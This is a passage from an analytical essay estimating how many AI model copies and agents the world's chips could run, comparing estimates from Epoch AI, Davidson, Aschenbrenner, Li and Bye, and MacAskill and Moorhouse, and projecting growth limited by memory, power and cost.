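| 20 tokens of data per weight | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 25 million |
| Low brain-based figure, used by Karnofsky | 10¹⁴ | 200 million |
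| Same cost per token as Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10¹³ | 2 billion |

The first row is the least plausible. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and a developer that kept to that amount would end up with a model with 10¹⁷ weights, or some 370,000 per token. The method then gives 9,000 copies whatever the size of the training run, because the compute needed to run each copy grows in proportion to the cluster's computing power.

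The brain-based rows do not depend on how developers build their models. Joe Carlsmith compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. One starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second and each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

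A brain-based figure is therefore an estimate of how much compute could be enough, and actual models may use more or less. Epoch AI estimates that an instance of GPT-5 uses about 50 to 300 times less than Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Dividing a cluster's computing power by 10¹⁵ would badly undercount the instances of GPT-5 it could run. The result might still be a reasonable guess at how many workers with the full range of human abilities a future system could supply, but nobody has such a system yet to check it against.

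Estimates of human equivalents also depend on the rate at which a person is assumed to process words. The cluster in the worked example, which can run 600,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each, produces 6 million tokens per second. Aschenbrenner put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens per minute, and at that rate the cluster's output is equivalent to 3.6 million people. The equivalent is about 5.2 million people at an average typing speed of 52 words per minute, and about 1.1 million at an average reading speed of 238 words per minute. Davidson used 10 words per second, intended as a generous allowance for all of a person's writing, speaking and thinking, which gives 450,000 people.

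These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because analysts have better information. They can estimate how many chips a company uses for inference without working backwards from a training run, and they can infer the compute needed per token from prices and measured speeds. Davidson's rule implied that GPT-5 would need about 10 trillion FLOP per token, while Epoch AI later estimated 100 to 600 billion. Part of the gap arises because Davidson assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which it probably did not do. Even so, compute per token appears to have fallen from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which favours Aschenbrenner's assumption over Davidson's.

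Davidson's estimate for GPT-5 was also low. He expected 3 million instances running at 10 tokens per second. At that speed, the inference chips that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in 2025 could run about 17 to 115 million. However, his figure was for the cluster used in a single training run, which is much smaller than OpenAI's stock of inference chips.

### Paying for the copies

A company that rents chips for training has to pay again to use them after the run ends. It may have spent its whole budget by then, so it may not be able to afford an equal amount of time running the model.

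In the 600,000-copy example, if an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour, the cluster consists of 30,000 chips and costs $60,000 an hour, or 10 cents per copy. Running all the copies for as long as the training lasted would cost about $170 million, the same as the training. Investors who had paid that much for an uncertain project would have good reason to pay it again once the model worked, provided that an hour of a copy's work was worth more than 10 cents. As computing gets cheaper, other companies could also afford both the training and the copies. The cost could delay the copies, but it is unlikely to prevent them if the model does skilled work.

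A developer that used its training cluster to run copies of its last model would need other chips to train the next one. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises this problem and suggests, as a very rough guess, that AI laboratories would put 60% of their compute into serving customers, 30% into training the next model and 10% into experiments. With that split, the chips serving customers have twice the computing power of the training cluster, so a developer could keep training and still run twice as many copies as the method gives.

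The magazine's objection is stronger for copies that do AI research. They would take compute away from experiments, which the magazine regards as the main limit on research. It concludes that a laboratory should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researcher. That seems too strong, because copies could also write code, check results and stop bad experiments early, all of which save compute or staff time. But the objection is still a good reason to doubt that a laboratory would use its whole cluster to run AI researchers.

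### Work per copy

If a copy needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to do the same job, the 600,000 copies do the work of only 600 people thinking at 10 tokens per second.

When most of these estimates appeared, chatbots answered without long reasoning. Aschenbrenner expected models to become more capable by thinking for longer, and he roughly equated hundreds of thousands of tokens with a person's working week. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person one hour, about 40 times as many as his scale implied.

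The figure of 2N operations per token leaves out the computation needed to refer back to everything the instance has read and written, which grows as a session gets longer. Waiting for data from memory also slows the chips. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that an H100 running GPT-4 reached only about 15% of its theoretical output. If the same chips had reached 40% during training, the method would overstate the number of copies by a factor of about 2.7. Todd thought future chips might reach 50%, which would remove this error.

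Forecasters disagree about how strongly memory also limits which chips can run a large model. In a discussion under *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, one participant doubted that the memory in a single group of tightly linked chips was a major constraint, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek spreads the decoding of its V3 model across at least 320 chips.

The first system able to do a full range of human work might need far more computation to run than later systems. Davidson argued that developers could build such a system early by using a huge amount of computation on each task, before they had trained a model that could do the work with less. He therefore expected the first AI workforce to be smaller than the human one. The AI workforce could then grow quickly. If a copy initially needed a thousand times as much computation as a later version, switching to the later version would allow a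 thousand times as many copies on the same chips.

### Chips outside the cluster

The method counts only the chips used in the training run. Karnofsky expected the number of copies to grow beyond the first few hundred million, since those copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each chip. He thought this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

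A company whose AI could do any remote job could outbid almost every other user of rented computing. If two companies had such systems, they would bid against each other, and the rented chips would run copies of one or the other. This assumes that each extra copy would remain valuable. But as the number of copies rose, the price of their work would probably fall and the rent on chips would rise, until renting more chips was no longer profitable.

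A government that feared theft of the weights, or a company that feared losing control of the system, might also refuse to use outside chips and keep every copy on machines it guarded itself. A war that interrupted the supply of chips from Taiwan would limit the population to what existing hardware could run. In either case, the number of copies could stay near its starting level for years if the software did not improve.

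A reader of Amodei's 2024 essay raised a related objection. The reader thought the essay treated the AI population as fixed at about a million for five to ten years after powerful AI arrived, and saw no reason for it to stop growing there. Another reader replied that Amodei, in a footnote, expects AI to keep improving, with its effects limited by things other than intelligence. That reply is about what additional ability could achieve and doesn't explain why developers would stop adding copies as they acquired more chips.

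## How many copies the installed chips can run

Since 2025, Epoch AI has estimated AI populations by counting chips instead of working backwards from a training run. It published estimates for OpenAI's chips in October 2025, for the newest Nvidia chips worldwide in May 2026, and, in October 2026, for all the AI chips that memory suppliers could equip from 2025 through 2027. The results range from 7 million digital workers to nearly 2 billion agents, largely because the estimates cover different hardware and use different units.

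### OpenAI's chips in 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a median estimate of 7 million digital workers. They divided the roughly 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number of tokens that would match a person's working day.

The output figure is based partly on an extrapolation of ChatGPT's traffic. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Growth at that rate would have brought it to about 4 billion a day by September. As a check, Epoch AI noted that Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. The check is rough because Google's total probably includes input as well as output.

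The article's subtitle puts the number of digital workers in the "tens of millions", well above the median of 7 million. The subtitle may refer to the average instead. If the uncertainty is lognormal (the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve), a median of 7 million and a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million give an average of about 50 million. A small chance of several hundred million workers raises the average that far. Epoch AI also describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 workers as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which fits 50 million but not 7 million. The median is the better answer to how many workers OpenAI could probably match, since on these figures the true number is equally likely to be above or below it.

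The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, so OpenAI could match the work of 7 million people only if it used all its inference chips for such tasks and customers had that much of this work to give it.

Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do a debugging task for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. An AI workforce of seven million would also be about 700 times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI thought worked at the leading AI developers, so if even a small part of it could do their research, it would outnumber them.

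### Tokens from the newest Nvidia chips

When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output based on the company's chips, much of the uncertainty came from not knowing what fraction of their rated speed the chips achieve. In its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead calculated the output of a 72-chip rack from the rack's arithmetic and memory speeds, then multiplied by the number of racks.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips, enough for 48,000 racks. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, that each user received at least 35 tokens per second, and that each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The last two columns below show its results divided by 35 tokens per second and by the number of chips.

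| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Instances at once | Instances per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom because the inputs get longer. The input becomes 16 times as long while the reply stays the same length, so the chips read 16 times as much text for each token they write. Passing each token through the model's weights takes the same work however long the input is, so that part of the work rises 16-fold. The model also relates each token to the ones before it, and that work grows with the square of the input's length, so it rises about 256-fold. The total work combines both parts, so the fall in output lies between the two figures.

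Memory traffic also grows, because a session's cache takes up about 280 megabytes with 8,000 tokens of input and about 4.5 gigabytes with 128,000.

The bottom row is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange, with the whole input processed from scratch. A coding agent sends mostly the same input at every step, with a little added at the end, so the operator can cache the results from the previous step and reuse them. More than 85% of the agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Caching removes most of the repeated arithmetic, but the cache takes up memory for as long as the operator keeps it, including while the agent waits for a tool to finish.

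The top row may be too high. Epoch AI first calculated a theoretical 36 billion tokens per second for the shorter requests, then reduced this to 20 billion after comparing its calculation with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model. The calculation had overestimated output in those runs by a factor of five on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. Even those runs used much smaller systems than a full 72-chip rack, so the figure for the world's racks extrapolates well beyond the tests.

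### Agents on the memory shipped through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, included chips that manufacturers have yet to build. They could do this because they started from shipments of high-bandwidth memory. Suppliers can't make enough of it to meet demand, so the amount they ship limits how many AI chips all the designers together can produce. In outline, the calculation is:

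agents = HBM shipped ÷ HBM per GB300 × agents per GB300

A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of HBM. Dividing projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 by that amount gives a number of GB300 equivalents, whatever chips the memory goes into.

The number of agents a chip can serve depends on the model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so outsiders can test it, and in the AgentPerf benchmark each GB300 chip could serve 57.5 agents. Li and Bye estimated that the projected hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using this model. If they used the AgentPerf result, that hardware is equivalent to about 33 million GB300s. By comparison, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips from its newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, through October 2025, according to Epoch AI.

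Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. According to Epoch AI, Jason Li's full report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, uses the cost of an hour of agent work as well as memory supply and serving benchmarks. A model that costs more per hour presumably uses more hardware, although its price also includes an unknown profit margin.

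The report's range for frontier models is 33 to 171 million agents running at once. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the lowest result among five models. Stewart treats the 1.9 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the upper bound. On 33 million chips, the frontier range would be roughly one to five agents per chip.

Li and Bye then converted agents into full-time workers by counting hours. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 employees who each work 40. At that rate, 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents as many as about 8 billion, which is almost the number of people in the world. Even the lowest figure exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

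### Why memory matters twice

Memory limits both the number of chips that manufacturers can make and the number of agents each chip can serve. A model's weights take up the same amount of a system's memory however many agents are running, and the agents' caches must fit in the rest. Extra memory can therefore raise the number of agents more than proportionally.

In *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a test by the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, a system of B300 chips running 384 coding sessions at once kept about 43 million tokens of cached context (about 112,000 per session), compared with 22 million (about 57,000 per session) on a system of B200 chips. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but after the model's weights were loaded, it had room for about twice as much cache.

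Real coding sessions are often longer than the B200 system could hold. Another instalment of SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the median input in the sessions SemiAnalysis replayed was 88,000 tokens, and that a tenth of inputs exceeded 272,000. AgentPerf's requests average about 27,000 tokens. If agents in 2027 work with inputs as long as those in the SemiAnalysis test, each chip will serve far fewer than 57.5 agents, and the upper bound of 1.9 billion is too high for that kind of work.

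Counting chips by their memory also understates the differences between generations. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of context already cached and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 with only about twice the memory. Nvidia's next platform, the VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 with roughly the same memory per chip.

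A count based only on memory therefore overstates what the H200s shipped in early 2025 can do and understates what VR200s will do. The later shipments are much larger, so the second error probably matters more and would make the agent estimate too low on this point. The index also has errors. In measured runs of the model Kimi K3 that Epoch AI compared with the index, the GB300's output was about half the calculated value.

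The index also shows that older chips would add little to Epoch AI's estimate of token supply. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak AI computing power but about 73% of its capacity to run agents. Multiplying the May 2026 figures by 2.5 to account for the 60% of computing power outside GB200s and GB300s would therefore overstate how many tokens all the world's chips could produce.

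Other shortages could replace memory as the limit. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, names logic chips, memory and power as the main bottlenecks. A shortage of logic chips, the processors themselves, would leave some HBM without processors to use it. For now, the memory shortage looks likely to last. Micron, a large memory maker, expects memory and storage to become scarcer in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

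### Comparing the estimates

| | OpenAI's digital workers | World token supply | Agent population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| Hardware | About 480,000 H100 equivalents | 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | Chips using the HBM shipped from 2025 through 2027 |
| Model | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 | Five models, from Claude Fable 5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
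| Method | Tokens produced per day ÷ tokens in a human working day | Output per rack × number of racks | Chips that memory allows × agents per chip |
| Result | 7 million digital workers | 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second | 33 to 171 million frontier agents, or 1.9 billion with an efficient open model |
| Instances at once | About 6 million | 14 to 570 million | 33 million to 1.9 billion |
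| Range reflects | Statistical uncertainty, from 400,000 to 300 million workers | Length of the input | Mostly the choice of model |

Only the OpenAI estimate has a statistical confidence interval. The range for token supply comes from three kinds of request, so it would remain even if Epoch AI knew every chip's performance exactly. The range for agents would also remain, because an operator can run a few agents on a large model or many on a smaller one.

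The May and October 2026 estimates can be compared for inputs of similar length. Epoch AI's calculation gives about 50 instances per chip for 25,000-token inputs, and AgentPerf found 57.5 agents per GB300 with inputs that averaged 27,000 tokens. The models, speed targets and use of caching differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that tens of agents per chip is a reasonable figure for an efficient open model with inputs of that length. The frontier range is much less certain because it depends on models whose size is secret.

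### Who has the chips

Running frontier agents on every available chip would require the chips' owners to switch most of them from the other work they do now. Global AI computing capacity exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. OpenAI's 1.1 million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2025 would be about 7% of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

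That share understates how much hardware runs frontier models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count those chips as the developer's. Google also has its own frontier models, but Epoch AI is unsure how much of the computing power used by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supports Google's ordinary business.

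Developers also need chips for training and research. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the same share of the chips in 2027 as in 2025, and each used 44% of its chips for inference, as OpenAI did in late 2025, they would use 9% to 13% of the total to run models. Those chips could run 3 to 23 million frontier agents, rather than 33 to 171 million.

That is roughly how many agents those companies would run if they kept allocating their chips the same way. They could run more on the same hardware by moving chips from other uses to agents if agents earned more. Li and Bye's revenue calculation assumed that 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers, which they considered conservative. At that share, the hardware would run 7 to 34 million frontier agents for customers.

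The number of copies running also depends on how busy operators keep their chips. Li and Bye's conversion to workers assumes that every agent works through nights and weekends, but a company that keeps spare capacity for busy hours will run fewer agents at other times. This problem affects the OpenAI estimate less because that estimate draws partly on actual traffic.

### Getting the chips running

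HBM shipped in 2027 may not support any agents that year. A chip maker must first attach the memory to a processor, a server maker must build the rack, and the rack needs a building with power and cooling. Li and Bye acknowledge that slow construction could delay the hardware's use.

In an interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel noted that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were forecast to invest $600 billion in 2026. That would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing for a year, far more than the companies could bring online in that time, so much of the money pays for capacity that will arrive later.

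GB300 systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro served 61,400 agents per megawatt in the AgentPerf benchmark, according to Wccftech. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts of power, and operators would need that much by the end of 2027 to run all the agents on schedule. All the AI chips counted in January 2026 needed about a third as much, a little over 10 gigawatts, which is roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder.

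If data centres open a year late, they run the same number of agents, just a year later than planned, unless the owners have replaced the chips by then. A lasting power shortage would limit the population more, because some chips would stay switched off.

### What an agent's hour is worth

Li and Bye point out that the factor of 4.2 compares only hours worked. They add that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of agents' work varies.

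The OpenAI estimate's method can account for both speed and quality. An agent producing 35 tokens per second generates about 21 million tokens in a week. Based on METR's software tasks, a person's five-day week corresponds to 4 to 40 million GPT-5 tokens. One agent would then do the work of between half a person and five people, which puts the factor of 4.2 near the top of the range. For 33 to 171 million agents, this gives about 17 to 900 million workers instead of 140 to 720 million. The token counts come from a 2025 model and from software tasks, and newer models doing other kinds of work could need many more tokens or far fewer.

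This calculation assumes that the agents can do the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model that falls short on a whole assignment may still do parts of it well. But a person would then have to assign those parts, check the results and do the rest, which would reduce how much human work each agent replaces.

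## How fast capacity is growing

The number of AI copies the world could run grows as chip makers sell more and better chips and as developers find ways to run models with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and that the price of a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. A well-known claim that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year combines hardware growth with falling prices.

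### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At those rates, capacity doubles every six to eight months. Epoch AI converted each quarter's chip sales into H100 equivalents and fitted an exponential trend to them. The sales figures are also estimates, based on revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports.

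The trend is for quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presents it as growth in total capacity. Sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only if sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time, and they haven't. Adding up the central estimates in Epoch AI's January 2026 sales data gives the following totals, in H100 equivalents.

| Third quarter of | Sold in the quarter | Growth over a year | Total sold since the start of 2022 | Growth over a year |
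|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 390,000 | 5.3 times | 1.0 million | |
| 2024 | 1.4 million | 3.5 times | 5.0 million | 4.8 times |
| 2025 | 3.9 million | 2.9 times | 16.5 million | 3.3 times |

Some of the apparent slowdown comes from gaps in the data. Figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, which exaggerates growth between 2023 and 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, quarterly sales grew 2.6 times in the year to the third quarter of 2024 and 3.1 times in the following year.

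Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.5 times a year since 2024 is down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

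If sales grew 2.5 times a year from their 2025 level, the total would grow about 2.7 times in the first year and 2.6 times in the second. A factor of around 2.5 is therefore a better starting point for projections than 3.3.

Epoch AI counts all chips sold, whether or not they are running, and doesn't subtract those that wear out. This makes little difference while growth is fast. If operators retired every chip after five years, retired chips would make up about 0.3% of the total with growth of 3.3 times a year, but 13% with growth of 1.5 times a year. Wear would therefore matter much more if the buildout slowed.

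### Capacity for agents

Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity to run AI agents, which covers memory and links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Over the same period, the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in running models, grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

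Memory speed has also improved faster than arithmetic speed over a longer period. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for computing power. Epoch AI estimates bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments by the known bandwidth of each chip. It has to estimate how quickly buyers moved from the H100 to the H200, which has faster memory, because Nvidia reports their sales together.

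Epoch AI expects capacity to grow at the pace of memory only temporarily. Faster memory lets chips do more work as long as they spend much of their time waiting for data. Once memory is fast enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so in the long run capacity grows only as fast as the slower-growing of the two. When Epoch AI modelled capacity growth for both short and long inputs, the results were close to the 3.4 for computing power.

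The same reasoning applies to the 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity. If it continued for four years while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, each unit of arithmetic would support almost ten times as much agent work as it does now. That would be possible only if chips now spend at least nine tenths of their time waiting for data or for each other. Some may, but the possible gain shrinks as waiting time falls.

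The 4.6 figure comes from a year that also included the eightfold step from the H200 to the GB300. The next step, to the VR200, is only about 2.2-fold. Agent capacity could still grow faster than arithmetic capacity for another year or two as data centres replace older chips, but 4.6 is a poor guide to growth over a decade.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

The hardware trends don't include gains from more efficient models. Developers rarely publish how much computation their models need, so analysts use prices instead. They choose a score on a test, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and measure how fast the price per token falls.

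Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest rate cannot last long, because two years of it would cut a price of $20 per million tokens to about a four-hundredth of a cent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a price fall of around 10-fold a year, based on a single case. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better and faster model cost about $0.04, 500 times less. That works out at about 8-fold a year over three years, or about 15-fold a year over the two and a third years between the two dates, so 10-fold is a reasonable round number for this case.

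The better model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A small model can match an older, larger one on such a test and still do worse on long tasks. In that case, the price of matching all of the older model's abilities would fall more slowly than the price of matching its test score. Prices per token also don't show how many tokens a task takes. If the price of a token falls tenfold while models use five times as many tokens on each task, the price of a task only halves.

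### The claim of 25-fold growth

To estimate how fast AI could add to the world's research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied the 10-fold gain in efficiency by the growth in computing power available for running models, which is very roughly 2.5-fold a year. They concluded that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year at a given level of ability.

This counts better chips twice. The price of a token depends on how much computation it takes, what the computation costs and how much profit the seller makes:

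price per token = computation per token × cost of computation × seller's markup

Only the first of these affects how many copies fit on a given amount of hardware. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.49 times a year, so if markups stay the same, a 10-fold fall in price means computation per token falls about 6.7-fold. The 2.5-fold growth in computing power already includes the better chips, so multiplying it by 6.7 gives capacity growth of about 17-fold.

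The 17-fold estimate could be off if sellers' profit margins changed. If sellers had cut their gross margin from 50% to zero over the same two and a third years, computation per token would have fallen only about 5-fold a year, and the AI population would have grown about 12-fold a year. If margins rose instead, the population would have grown more than 17-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument for the 10-fold gain that doesn't depend on prices. They estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective training compute" more than 10-fold a year. They assumed, as a very rough rule, that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. If that rule holds, the efficiency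 gain is about 10-fold and the double-counting objection fails.

This second argument requires training budgets to keep growing, though. If they stayed fixed, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, and the population would grow 7.5-fold a year. The growth in training compute is also uncertain. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for 2022 to 2024.

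The argument also assumes that developers use all their gains from training to reduce the computation needed to run models. They could instead use those gains to make models more capable. If each year's best model takes as much computation to run as the previous year's, the number of copies of the best model can grow only as fast as the hardware, about 2.5 times a year. If the best models get larger, the number of copies grows more slowly. If models reason for longer, output also grows more slowly, because the same number of copies finish fewer tasks.

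In practice, developers do both. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people tend to use models close to the frontier of ability, so much of the gain goes into better models. They argue that 25 therefore underestimates growth in research effort, since a developer that could have had twice as many copies but chose smarter ones presumably expected to get more from them. They also left out a further threefold yearly gain from improvements made after a model's main training, which would raise 25 to 75.

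This is a good reason to think that the value of AI output could grow faster than the number of copies. It is weaker evidence about research effort, because a company may choose a smarter model to attract customers or beat a competitor even if more copies of an older one would do more research. It also doesn't justify using 25 as a forecast of population growth, because a smaller population of better copies is still smaller, even if its work is as valuable as that of 25 million copies with last year's ability.

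MacAskill and Moorhouse did not expect the efficiency gains to continue at 10-fold a year. They thought effective training compute could grow about ten-million-fold over a decade before reaching limits, which averages 5-fold a year. If hardware still grew 2.5-fold a year, the AI population would then grow about 12.5-fold a year by their rule.

### "500 times faster"

MacAskill and Moorhouse also wrote that total AI cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. Their chart shows human research effort growing at about 4% a year. AI growth by a factor of 25 a year is an increase of 2,400%, or about 600 times the human rate.

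That comparison depends on the length of the period, because compounding in the faster series inflates the ratio more over longer periods. Over one month, the same two growth rates give increases of 30.8% and 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Over ten years, the ratio would be about 200 trillion.

Continuous growth rates avoid this problem. A quantity that multiplies by g each year has a continuous rate of ln g, so the ratio is:

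ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04 = 3.219 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 82

If AI labour grew 25-fold a year, it would double every 2.6 months, about 82 times as often as human research labour, which doubles every 17.7 years. With the corrected growth factor of 17, the ratio is about 72. With hardware growth alone, at 2.5 times a year, it is about 23.

The correction has little effect on the main argument, which starts from the point when AI contributes as much research effort as people do. If AI effort then grew 25-fold in a year and human effort grew 4%, the total would be 13 times as large. It would be 4.3 times as large if AI effort grew 7.5-fold, and 1.8 times as large if AI effort grew 2.5-fold. The choice of growth factor therefore matters far more than whether the ratio is 500 or 82. These calculations don't estimate when, or whether, AI will reach that starting point.

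### From one million copies to eight billion

Suppose that the world can run one million copies of a system with some given ability. To reach eight billion, or about one for every living person, the number must multiply by 8,000. At a growth factor of g, this takes:

years = ln 8,000 ÷ ln g

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Years to 8 billion | What the rate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 9.1 months | 9.8 | Computing power grows as fast as chip sales have since 2024, and each copy needs the same computation |
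| 3.3 | 7.0 months | 7.5 | Computing power grows at its fitted rate since 2022, and each copy needs the same computation |
| 4.6 | 5.5 months | 5.9 | Memory and links keep improving as they did in the year to mid-2026, and agents use the same model and equally long sessions |
| 7.5 | 4.1 months | 4.5 | Computing power grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation per copy threefold |
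| 17 | 2.9 months | 3.2 | The price of a fixed ability falls 10-fold, and the part due to cheaper chips counts only once |
| 25 | 2.6 months | 2.8 | Computation per copy falls 10-fold, with all progress in training going into cheaper copies |

An AI population growing 25-fold a year would go from one million to the size of humanity in less than three years. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost a decade. The human population, growing at its present 0.85% a year, would increase by about 9% in that decade.

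Even a tenfold uncertainty about today's population changes the date less than the choice between a hardware trend and the 25-fold claim. Starting from ten million copies instead of one million brings the date forward by 1.9 years at a growth factor of 3.3 a year, and by about eight and a half months at a factor of 25.

The right row depends on what is counted. Growth near the top row is most plausible for copies of whatever model is best at the time, because developers have been using much of their progress to improve that model. Growth of 7.5 to 17 times a year is more plausible for copies that match a fixed standard, such as the ability of today's best agents, as long as training budgets keep rising.

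### What could slow growth before 2030

All these rates depend on builders continuing to find enough power, memory, chips and money. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. By July, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

Newer chips usually need less power for the same computing capacity. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B200 has a rated power of about 475 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with 700 for an H100 and nearly 1,300 for the older A100. The newer B300 is slightly worse than the B200, at about 550 watts.

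OpenAI's computing power per watt rose about 1.3-fold a year. If the world's chips improve at that rate and total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year from its January 2026 level, the chips would need about 140 gigawatts by January 2030, more than a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. That is hard to imagine without a very fast expansion of power supply in several countries. If total computing power instead grows 3.3-fold a year, the chips would need over 400 gigawatts, or most of average US electricity use, which looks unrealistic.

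Capacity could not keep growing 3.3-fold a year for the 7.5 years in the worked example either. If it did, the world's AI chips would end up needing about 11,000 gigawatts, roughly three times the average output of all the world's power stations today. A population starting at one million could still reach eight billion, because one million copies of an efficient model use a tiny fraction of today's chips and operators could give them a larger share.

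Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars if trends continue. Finding that much power at one site is mainly a problem for training, because the copies of a finished model that make up an AI population can run in many smaller data centres, wherever power is available.

Memory is expensive as well as scarce. By May 2026 it made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that share, doubling memory prices would raise component costs by about two thirds. Chip designers could respond by putting less memory on each chip, but then each chip would serve fewer agents.

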